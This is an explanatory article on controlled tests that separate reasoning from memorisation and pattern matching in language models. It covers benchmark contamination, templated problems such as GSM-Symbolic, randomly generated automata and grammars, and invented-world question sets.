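# Controlled tests that separate reasoning from pattern matching in language models

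## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words likely to come next. It learns to do this mainly during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting text from a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and program code. Later stages teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right.

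A model may answer a test question correctly by applying the rule under test or by pattern matching, which means producing an answer from its resemblance to training text without applying the rule. Pattern matching can work because the training text is so large that it may contain the question, the answer, or something close to both. The share of questions a model gets right therefore doesn't show how it reached its answers. Controlled tests try to distinguish the two methods by using questions on which a model that applies the rule should score differently from one that matches patterns.

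### Four routes to one answer

Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, give contestants sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, for example. Contestants work out enough of the grammar to translate new sentences. If the language is Welsh and the new sentence is "A doctor went to Wales", the right answer is *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*. A model could reach that answer in at least four ways.

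A model that correctly answers an Olympiad problem could have memorised the solution. Olympiads put past problems online, so these problems and their solutions may well be in the pretraining text. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items or their answers in the training data.

It could also use stored knowledge, meaning facts and regularities held in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model that has processed a great deal of Welsh can translate the sentence without having seen this puzzle. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LingOly-TOO* that a Welsh puzzle is trivial for GPT-5 because it can already translate Welsh. When they deleted the information needed to solve the puzzle, the older GPT-4o still produced *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*. This is not cheating, and a contestant who grew up speaking Welsh would have the same advantage.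 But the puzzle then tests the solver's vocabulary instead of the intended skill of working out a grammar from examples.

The model could also exploit a superficial cue. *Meddyg* looks like "medic", and if the question only asks which Welsh sentence goes with which English one, that resemblance may be enough to answer it without any grammar. Such cues have undermined well-known tests. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) describes the case of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", where the solver has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer, so the designers expected that only knowledge of the world would help. Language models passed 90% by 2020. Researchers then found that simple word associations, such as "racecar" with "fast", solved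 more than a tenth of the items. Models even scored above chance after researchers removed the first half of each sentence, which left no legitimate basis for an answer.

Finally, the model could infer two rules from the sheet and apply them to a new sentence, as the puzzle asks. Welsh puts the verb first, and the name *Cymru* becomes *Gymru* after *i* ("to"). The marker would see the same four words whether the model used these rules or reached the answer in one of the other ways.

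### A matter of degree

Real models mix these routes, sometimes on a single item. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), researchers changed the numbers in mathematics problems so that the old answers were no longer correct. Without a written chain of reasoning, models still gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases. When they could write out new reasoning, the share fell, to below 20% in most languages for the largest model. The paper concludes that models largely recompute. That is somewhat generous, because a model that doesn't repeat the old answer hasn't necessarily computed the new one. But the results clearly show some recall, and less of it when the same model can write out its reasoning.

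Memorisation and reasoning can also share components inside a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised deliberately wrong answers to some training problems but still solved others properly. The components used to solve problems properly appeared to be a subset of those used to reproduce the memorised errors, so memorisation in these models built on the general method.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, go further and argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are ends of one spectrum. They place a model on it by how much preceding text each next word depends on. They trained a small model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122 from worked solutions, and varied how often those solutions restated the current equation. With a restatement after every operation,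 each step depended only on the last line or so, and the model became more accurate with fewer examples. With no restatements, it did no better than a model trained to give the answer without any working. Models at the step-by-step end, which restated the equation often, tended to carry mistakes forward when the researchers inserted a random operation into the working. Whether a model is reasoning or pattern matching therefore rarely has a yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to ask how much of a score depends on resemblance to training text.

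### Looking in the training data

One way to investigate how a model reached an answer is to look at its training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public 800-gigabyte dataset used to pretrain GPT-J-6B, and then asked the model to multiply each number by 1 through 50. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J-6B did more than 20 percentage points better with 24, which is more common in the Pile. In one example, it correctly gave 24 times 18 as 432 but gave 23 times 18 as 462 instead of 414.

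They summarized this with a performance gap, which is generally the score on the familiar version of a test minus the score on the controlled version. Here it was accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, with a gap of 77.6 points. It got 88.2% of additions right, but the gap was still 16.8 points. Accuracy approached 100% and the gap vanished only for converting decades to years, which amounts to writing a zero at the end. Even the less frequent numbers were not rare in any ordinary sense, since they occurred on the order of millions of times.

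Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the errors, because a confound, something that varies along with the feature under study, could explain the result instead. For example, common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 20 is easier than multiplying by 23 whatever method one uses. They also pointed out that a gap of zero would not prove reasoning. GPT-J-6B is long obsolete, and its arithmetic does not show how models of 2026 perform, but researchers still use the approach.

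One way to deal with confounds is to use matched conditions, which are versions of a test that differ only in the feature under study. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs in the test sentences with synonyms, which were mostly less common in the training text. They tested OLMo and Pythia, whose training data is public. On a test of everyday cause and effect, the larger OLMo model's score fell from 85% to 65%. Standard measures of word-for-word memorisation could not predict which items the models got right, so the models were relying on something looser than memorisation. The match is imperfect because a dictionary synonym can preserve the meaning but make the sentence odd, which may account for some of the drop.

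For most widely used models, nobody outside the developer can attempt either study. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Downloadable models are little better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable releases, and none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but a summary will not reveal whether a particular Welsh puzzle was included.

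Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They can hide one option of a published multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites results in which leading commercial models filled in the missing option at rates far above chance on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. This suggests the questions were in the training data, although a model that knows the subject well will sometimes guess a plausible option.

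Training data is hard to inspect even with full access to it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of a model called Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does the same job under other names. They found at least one such equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder competition set, though they sampled only 1% of the pretraining text (they searched the later training data in full). The filters developers use to remove test items look for matching strings, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

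Their follow-up experiment makes it even harder to separate memorising from generalising. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 started close to chance on it. If the pattern holds, the model learned something broader than individual answers but much narrower than a general skill, and a search for copied test items would not detect it.

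### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination has also made a benchmark that the industry relied on unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. Developers regularly quoted their scores when launching models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same.

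OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to fifteen turns per task, while a second model checked that GPT-5 was not giving the answers away. For some of the tasks, all three models reproduced the original human repair or exact details of the task text. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

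The other reason was bad tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

The two faults make each other worse. When hidden tests require something the task does not mention, recalling the published repair is nearly the only way to pass, so a correct answer is evidence that the model did not work it out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not, and placed it in roughly the right later release of the software. OpenAI compares this exposure to students seeing exam questions beforehand, who may not memorise the answers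 but will do better than students who have not seen the questions. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of the leading score, then 80.9%, came from exposure, and the evidence is not enough to make one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken because of faults in their prompts and tests. The newer questions had reduced contamination from training data, but broken tasks remained a problem.

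### What a controlled test adds

If nobody can inspect the training data properly, researchers can change the test question instead. A small calculation with made-up figures shows why this works.

Suppose there are two explanations for a model's success at Welsh puzzles, rule-following and recall, and they start out equally likely. "Recall" here covers both memorised answers and stored knowledge of Welsh. On an ordinary Welsh puzzle, a rule-following model succeeds with probability 0.9 and a recalling model with probability 0.85. The model succeeds. The probability that it was following the rule is now

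(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.51.

The correct answer has taught us almost nothing, because both explanations predicted it. Now disguise the puzzle, say by respelling the Welsh so that no word is recognisable while the grammar stays intact. Rule-following still succeeds with probability 0.9, but recall now succeeds with probability only 0.2. After a success, the probability of rule-following is

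(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two success rates, which is about 1.06 for the ordinary puzzle and 4.5 for the disguised one. Ten successes in a row on ordinary puzzles, treated as independent, would raise the probability only to 0.64, which is less than a single success on a disguised puzzle would. A benchmark with thousands of familiar items can therefore give a very precise score but little evidence of how the model achieved it.

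The calculation assumes that the disguise blocks recall and that it leaves the rules as easy to follow as before. Respelling the Welsh stops a model from using the resemblance between *meddyg* and "medic", but the model can still guess well on multiple-choice questions if the longest option is usually right. If the disguise also makes the rules harder to follow, a failure becomes hard to interpret, and failures need a separate calculation.

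A correct answer also does not establish external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the test that produced it. A model that solves respelled puzzles can extract a grammar from a short sheet on which every example is correct and every rule is recoverable. A linguist recording an undescribed language works from field notes that contain gaps, mistakes and disagreements between speakers. Solving puzzles, however many, does not show whether the model would be useful to that linguist.

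## Generating new test items from templates and formal rules

Programs can generate as many new test questions as researchers want, and questions first written after a model was trained are unlikely to be in its training data. Some programs use a template, which keeps the structure of an existing problem and draws new names and numbers. Others use a formal generator, which starts from an exact definition of a space of tasks, such as every grammar of a certain size, and draws one at random.

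### A template and two of its instances

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems written as short stories. In one of them, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls came in the tube? The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. The template for Sophie's problem replaces the name, the relative and all the numbers with variables. The three known quantities can each be between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. The program keeps a draw only if the three quantities and the answer add up to the total. Two possible draws appear below the original.

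| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie and her nephew (original) | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Maya and her cousin | 40 | 12 | 25 | 190 | 113 |
| Ruth and her brother | 87 | 64 | 38 | 336 | 147 |

A model that has memorised the answer 14 will get both new versions wrong, while one that subtracts the sum of the three quantities from the total will get both right if it makes no arithmetic errors. But the new versions use larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder than in the original, and this confound turned out to matter.

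### What GSM-Symbolic found in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 instances from each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them with eight worked examples in each prompt. Scores varied from test to test even though the questions required the same steps. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the difference was about 15. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Most models also scored lower on average on these tests than on the 100 original problems, which could mean that the originals were in their training data.

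The researchers also made a version in which each problem contains a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Small kiwis are still kiwis, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185. Scores fell sharply for every model, as these percentages show:

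| Model | Original problems | Redrawn | Redrawn, with irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

When the eight worked examples were instead solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, several models improved little, though some weaker ones improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

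### Objections to the statistics

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov challenged the findings on redrawn numbers. They pointed out that scores on different sets of 100 questions will vary by chance. If a model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/100). For Gemma2-9B, with p = 0.791, that is 4.1 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the scores varied less than this formula predicts. This is probably because all 50 tests use the same 100 templates, some of which are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard.

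Their second objection was about the size of the numbers. The template for Sophie's toys cannot produce the original problem, because its total of 62 and its answer of 14 both fall outside the permitted ranges. They measured how often two models made mistakes in additions of different lengths and used this to estimate the effect of smaller, more realistic ranges. With those ranges, Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three operations right rose from 82.1% to 86.6%. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only one of a hundred templates. For Llama3-8B the difference was only 0.8 points.

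The ICLR Blogposts analysis also tested whether each model's drop in score was larger than chance would explain. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the redrawn problems, and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. Even these results are doubtful, because the published table gives the base versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores as their instruction-trained versions, which looks like a copying error. The analysis found weak evidence of a drop across the models as a group.

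In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the drops in score are significant for most models under a different test, which compares the 50 new scores with the original score. That test treats the original score as exact, but it comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of about seven points. They accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, and said that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main point.

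Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight showed a statistically significant change, before any correction for testing 20 models. Długosz et al. confirmed that the numbers in the redrawn problems are larger overall, and after they allowed for this, the change was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight.

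Długosz and colleagues then varied the worked examples in the prompt to find the causes, which differed between models. Phi-2's deficit disappeared when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to the computer, so it had probably set the problems up correctly and miscalculated. The smallest Gemma model did better when it listed the known quantities under a heading before solving. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The redrawing may also have affected the other twelve models, because 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a fall of a few points.

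In the ICLR Blogposts analysis, too, every model did significantly worse with the irrelevant clause, and the drops are far too large for bigger numbers to explain.

### Newer models on the same problems

By 2025, changing the names and numbers in a problem made little difference to the strongest models. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *GSM-SEM* that accuracy was lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems by 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3 for GPT-5 and 2.2 for o3. They then had language models rewrite the stories as well, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, while keeping the numbers and the answer. On the rewritten GSM-Symbolic problems, the gaps grew to 6.7, 7.6 and 8.7 points.

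Part of that increase comes from how Singh and colleagues selected the items. Three older models attempted every candidate, and when their results all agreed, the researchers kept the candidate only if its similarity to the original fell within a middle range. This removed many problems that all three models solved, so the rest are harder than a random sample of rewrites. Under the strictest setting, which removed all the unanimous items, the average drop in score reached about 28% of the original score. Human reviewers checked the published items, so broken questions are unlikely to explain much of the drop, but the original problems were not filtered in the same way.

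The finding about irrelevant clauses has held up less well. Apple never released that part of the dataset, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant and approved only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the points total. On the 117 problems with approved clauses, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

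GPT-4o was the strongest general-purpose model in the 2024 paper, so its near-recovery suggests that ambiguity also caused much of the original fall in accuracy. A solver may reasonably assume that a detail is in the question for a purpose. But the new clauses are not Apple's, and the audit may have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second auditor, passed 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the falls were also indistinguishable from zero on the clauses it passed. Subtracting five in the kiwi problem still looks like a plain mistake by the models that did it.

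Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests by applying seven kinds of change, most at five levels of severity. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled rewording, spelling mistakes and altered layout well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences. All four fell below 80% of their usual accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a line telling the model to disregard the problem. They also tended to calculate an answer when the question had an impossible premise. The failures on conflicting instructions may have little to do with arithmetic, since a model that follows the wrong instruction may still be able to solve the problem.

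### Languages drawn at random

Every item drawn from a template resembles the original item, but a formal generator can produce items without starting from an original. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) used such a generator to make up tiny languages, each consisting of the strings of a, b and c that a simple machine accepts.

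The machine is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and letter read. If it finishes in an accepting state, the string belongs to the language. The table below defines an automaton with three states. It starts in state 0, its only accepting state.

| Current state | Reads a | Reads b | Reads c |
|---|---|---|---|
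| 0 (accepting) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On the string *bca*, the automaton goes from state 0 to 1, back to 0, and stays there, so it accepts the string. On *bb*, it goes from state 0 to 1 and then 2, so it rejects the string. If *a*, *b* and *c* stand for 0, 1 and 2, the language contains exactly the strings whose values add up to a multiple of three.

A three-state automaton has nine entries in its transition table, each with three possible values, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 tables. With three choices of starting state and eight ways to choose the accepting states, there are 472,392 automata. If automata that differ only in how their states are numbered are counted as one, 78,786 remain, which is the figure Gupta and colleagues give. They sampled at random from this space and discarded degenerate cases, such as automata in which every state accepts.

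People who write examples of automata tend to choose neat rules, such as "an even number of a's" or the divisibility rule above. Random sampling is no more likely to pick one of those than any of the thousands of rules that have no simple description, so most of the languages it produces are unlikely to appear in training data. A large training set could still contain all 78,786 automata, but the number grows so fast with more states that it could not contain most of the larger ones.

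Gupta and colleagues set two tasks. In one, the model receives 30 ten-letter strings that the automaton accepts, along with the first five letters of a new string, and has to add no more than five letters so that the automaton accepts the result. In the other, it receives a 30-letter string with a 1 after each letter that leaves the automaton in an accepting state and a 0 after every other letter. The last digit is missing, and the model has to supply it.

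They compared the models with n-gram predictors, which match short stretches of text without modeling the automaton that produced it. A 3-gram predictor looks at the last two characters, finds where the same pair occurred earlier, and predicts the character that followed it most often. When the automaton in the table reads *bbb*, it produces `b0b0b1`. The pair `0b` occurs twice, followed once by 0 and once by 1, because a 0 can mean either state 1 or state 2. A longer context resolves some of these ambiguities, but no n-gram predictor can solve every three-state language.

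| Method | Completing a string (%) | Predicting the next mark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all three-state automata | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram predictor | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram predictor | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Most common ending | 84.7 | not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random string, or always the same mark | 53.3 | 68.9 |

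No language model matched the 4-gram predictor on either task. Among the language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at completing strings, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, was the best at predicting marks. The "most common ending" method finds an ending that many of the example strings share and attaches it without looking at the five letters it must complete. It scored 84.7%, higher than every language model, which shows that many of the random languages are easy. Some accept every string that ends in *a*.

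These scores come from prompts that present the task as a bare sequence, and the models did better when the prompt explained the structure. When GPT-5 was told that a three-state automaton had produced the marks and was asked to reason step by step, it got 96.7% of them right, level with the exhaustive search. The older o3-mini rose from 74.7% to 86.1%, and to 92.4% when the prompt described the automaton as a house with three rooms, coloured walls and portals between the rooms. GPT-5 could therefore work out an unfamiliar automaton from a single marked string, but it often didn't look for one unless told it existed. Explaining the structure helped much less with completing strings, where GPT-5's best result was 87.5%, in the house version.

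Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. That conclusion is too strong, given how well GPT-5 did once it was told what to look for. The n-gram predictors also had an advantage, because their programmers had specified exactly how to use the examples. Still, noticing an unstated pattern is a large part of learning from examples, and the models did it worse than a very crude program. GPT-5's figures come from only 30 automata per task, so they are uncertain by about four to six points.

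Gupta and colleagues also read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written solutions to the house version of the divisibility automaton task, half of which were correct. Most included the rule that *a* changes nothing, and about half included the rule that *b* or *c* turns a 1 into a 0. A 3-gram predictor would learn these kinds of rule. None of the 60 solutions described the automaton as adding numbers.

### Grammars given as rules

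Gupta and colleagues gave models examples and left them to find the rules. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, did the opposite. Their program makes up a grammar, gives the model all of its rules and no examples, and asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. A very small grammar might have these four rules:

- S → A B
- B → A B
- A → x
- B → y

A string belongs to the language if the rules can produce it from S. For example, S becomes A B, which becomes *xy*. If B first becomes A B, the result is *xxy*. The string *yx* is impossible because the first symbol of every string comes from an A, and A can only become *x*.

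RELIC builds its grammars from randomly chosen rules of these two forms and removes rules that could never contribute to a finished string. Petty and colleagues published 200 grammars with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two. For each grammar, they aimed to produce ten valid and ten invalid strings of every length from 1 to 50. They made the valid strings by applying the rules at random, and the invalid ones by picking symbols at random and discarding any string the grammar could produce.

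OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate of the eight models at 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4% and the larger GPT-4.1 only 53.9%, partly because it called most strings invalid regardless of length. Accuracy fell as the grammars and strings grew, and every model was at or near chance on grammars with close to 500 rules. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact scores are out of date.

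The models' behaviour on longer strings is more informative. Standard methods for checking a string against a grammar need work that grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times as much. The models' reasoning got longer only until the strings reached 6 symbols for GPT-4.1-mini and 12 for o3, and then it got shorter. Petty and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models, and found a shift over the same range from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features. o4-mini agreed with human readers only 70% of the time and erred towards calling the reasoning guesswork, so the true shift may be smaller. The drop in reasoning length also suggests that the models moved away from applying the rules, and it doesn't depend on o4-mini's classifications.

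A model may therefore be able to use the right method but stop using it when the work gets long. Whether this happens is also at issue in a dispute over puzzles of adjustable size. The written reasoning also shows that some correct answers were luck. A small DeepSeek model correctly rejected an invalid string, but its reason was that the string did not contain the symbol *t27*, which was not in the grammar either.

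RELIC's program picks the symbols in invalid strings at random, so these strings can differ from valid ones in how often each symbol occurs. A model could use that difference to beat chance without applying any rules. Petty and colleagues suggest building invalid strings that resemble valid ones more closely. They also advise against giving models labelled examples, because a model could learn the difference from them.

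### New items, familiar methods

A newly drawn instance rules out a memorised answer, but the model may still have memorised the method. *VAR-MATH* (2025) applies templates to competition mathematics. One problem asks for the largest possible imaginary part of a complex number z that satisfies |1 + z + z²| = 4. The answer has the form √m/n, and contestants report m + n, which is 21. The template replaces the 4 with a variable X. The largest imaginary part is then √(4X + 3)/2, so m + n is 4X + 5. A model that remembers only 21 will fail when X is 5, because the answer is then 25, but a model that remembers the published solution only has to put the new number into it.

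Success on redrawn items is good evidence that a model can carry out a procedure, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the procedure itself. Whether this difference matters depends on the purpose of the test. A program that does school arithmetic, for example, needs only a reliable learned procedure.

A generator's output can also become training data. Singh and colleagues warn that published sets of variants become targets for memorisation, and they designed GSM-SEM to produce a new set each time. New sets protect against memorised items, but a developer can also run a public generator and train a model on any number of its problems. Gupta and colleagues say that some testing methods may be best left unpublished for this reason.

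Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a small version of this. They generated 10,000 problems from 50 templates, each with one clause added to make the problem harder, and trained Phi-3.5 on them. The model improved slightly on other templates of the same difficulty but got worse on problems with two added clauses. One small model is limited evidence, but the result suggests a way to check what a model has learned from a generator. If it has learned a general method, its accuracy should also improve on problems larger than any in its training data. If it has only learned patterns in the generator's output, such as the symbol frequencies of RELIC's invalid strings, the improvement should shrink or vanish when researchers change how the generator draws its items.

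## Replacing real people and places with invented ones

School arithmetic and artificial grammars depend on few facts about the world, so a program can freely generate new versions of them. Many other test questions are about real people and places, and a model may have already learned the answers. One example is "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it takes several facts in sequence. A model could look up the actor's birthplace, Vancouver, on one page and then the city's namesake, George Vancouver, on another. It could also recall both facts from pretraining.

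Old multi-hop tests lose their value as models learn more. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark whose designers meant its questions to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama-3.3-70B later scored over 26% on it without the text.

Changing a single fact doesn't solve the problem, because facts depend on one another. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) point out in *PhantomWiki* that moving Mozart's birth to 2025 would also require changing Beethoven's article, since the two might have met in 1787. Both groups therefore replaced whole sets of related facts at once.

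### Building two matching worlds

Gu and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". They began with the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, followed the links outward for eleven rounds, and kept a densely connected part in which every item has at least 19 links. Sampling without weights would mostly collect a few very common relations, such as "located in", so they weighted each relation by its number of available facts raised to the power 0.4. A relation with 100 facts therefore counted about six times as much as a relation with one.

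GPT-4o-mini then invented the new names from the type of thing to be named, such as "city" or "literary award", without seeing the original name. This avoids replacements like "Torioka" for Tokyo, which still suggests Japan. Where one name contained another, the model replaced the shorter one first and had to use the result in the longer one. Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. All dates were moved forward by 39 years, which keeps their order and the intervals between them. The data excluded populations and measurements because they can identify the original, as a height of 8,848 metres identifies Everest.

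GPT-5-mini wrote an article about each person, place or thing, using the invented names. The order matters here. A model writing about Austria might add something it knows about Vienna, but it knows nothing about an invented country and has to keep to the facts supplied. The model then tagged every name with an identification number and used the tags to put the real names back. The two versions of an article have the same sentences, as these details from one pair show:

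| Real world | Invented world |
|---|---|
| Robert Silverberg | Yardley Raleth Quor |
| Born 15 January 1935 in Brooklyn | Born 15 January 1974 in Myrthwood |
| Speaks English | Speaks Velthar |
| Hugo Award for Best Novella, 1969 | The Storyteller's Legacy, 2008 |
| Science fiction writer | Science fiction writer |

Each world has 6,290 articles containing about 161,000 facts. To test the disguise, Gu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that an article described something real under a false name and asked it to guess what. They discarded every article it identified. The check is strict in that models taking the actual test get no such hint, but a stronger model might identify more articles from clues such as dates. For example, the invented version of Mumbai belongs to one state from 11 May 1700 to 27 March 1707, and both dates are exactly 39 years after those of the real city's period under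 the Kingdom of England.

Human reviewers compared 798 facts with the articles and found no contradictions, and they approved all 30 pairs of questions they inspected. But a few errors remain. One published real-world question asks when someone began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that nobody changed back. The Mumbai article renames an encyclopaedia *The Midnight Library*, which is the title of a real and very popular novel.

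Other researchers have checked how unfamiliar their invented names are. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched for its names in the Pile, the only pretraining data of the models it tested. Depending on the kind of fact, the invented names appeared a median of 0 to 2 times, compared with 112 to 1,989 times for the real names. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models whose training data is not fully public. It describes its invented names as unfamiliar but doesn't guarantee that they are absent from that data.

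### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is a model's score in the real world and P_S is its score on the matching task in the invented ("synthetic") world. It is a performance gap in which the two versions of the test differ only in names and dates. A positive gap means that the model did better when it could draw on what it knew about the things named.

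The question-answering task has 1,200 pairs of questions, and each question requires two to four facts from different articles. In the invented world, the Ryan Reynolds question is about the birthplace of Derek Veylan, and the answer is Altheon Metronis. Models write free-form answers and are scored with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. The table shows GPT-5-mini's scores out of 100 under four conditions, and the range of gaps across all four models with published totals.

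| Help given to the model | Real world | Invented world | Gap | Gaps for all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 21.4 |
| One search before answering | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 25.4 |
| Searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 16.2 |
| Ten articles, including all those needed | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −2.0 |

The closed-book scores in the invented world are all below 2, so guessing hardly helps and the questions do not reveal their answers. The real-world scores of around 20 must therefore come mostly from stored knowledge.

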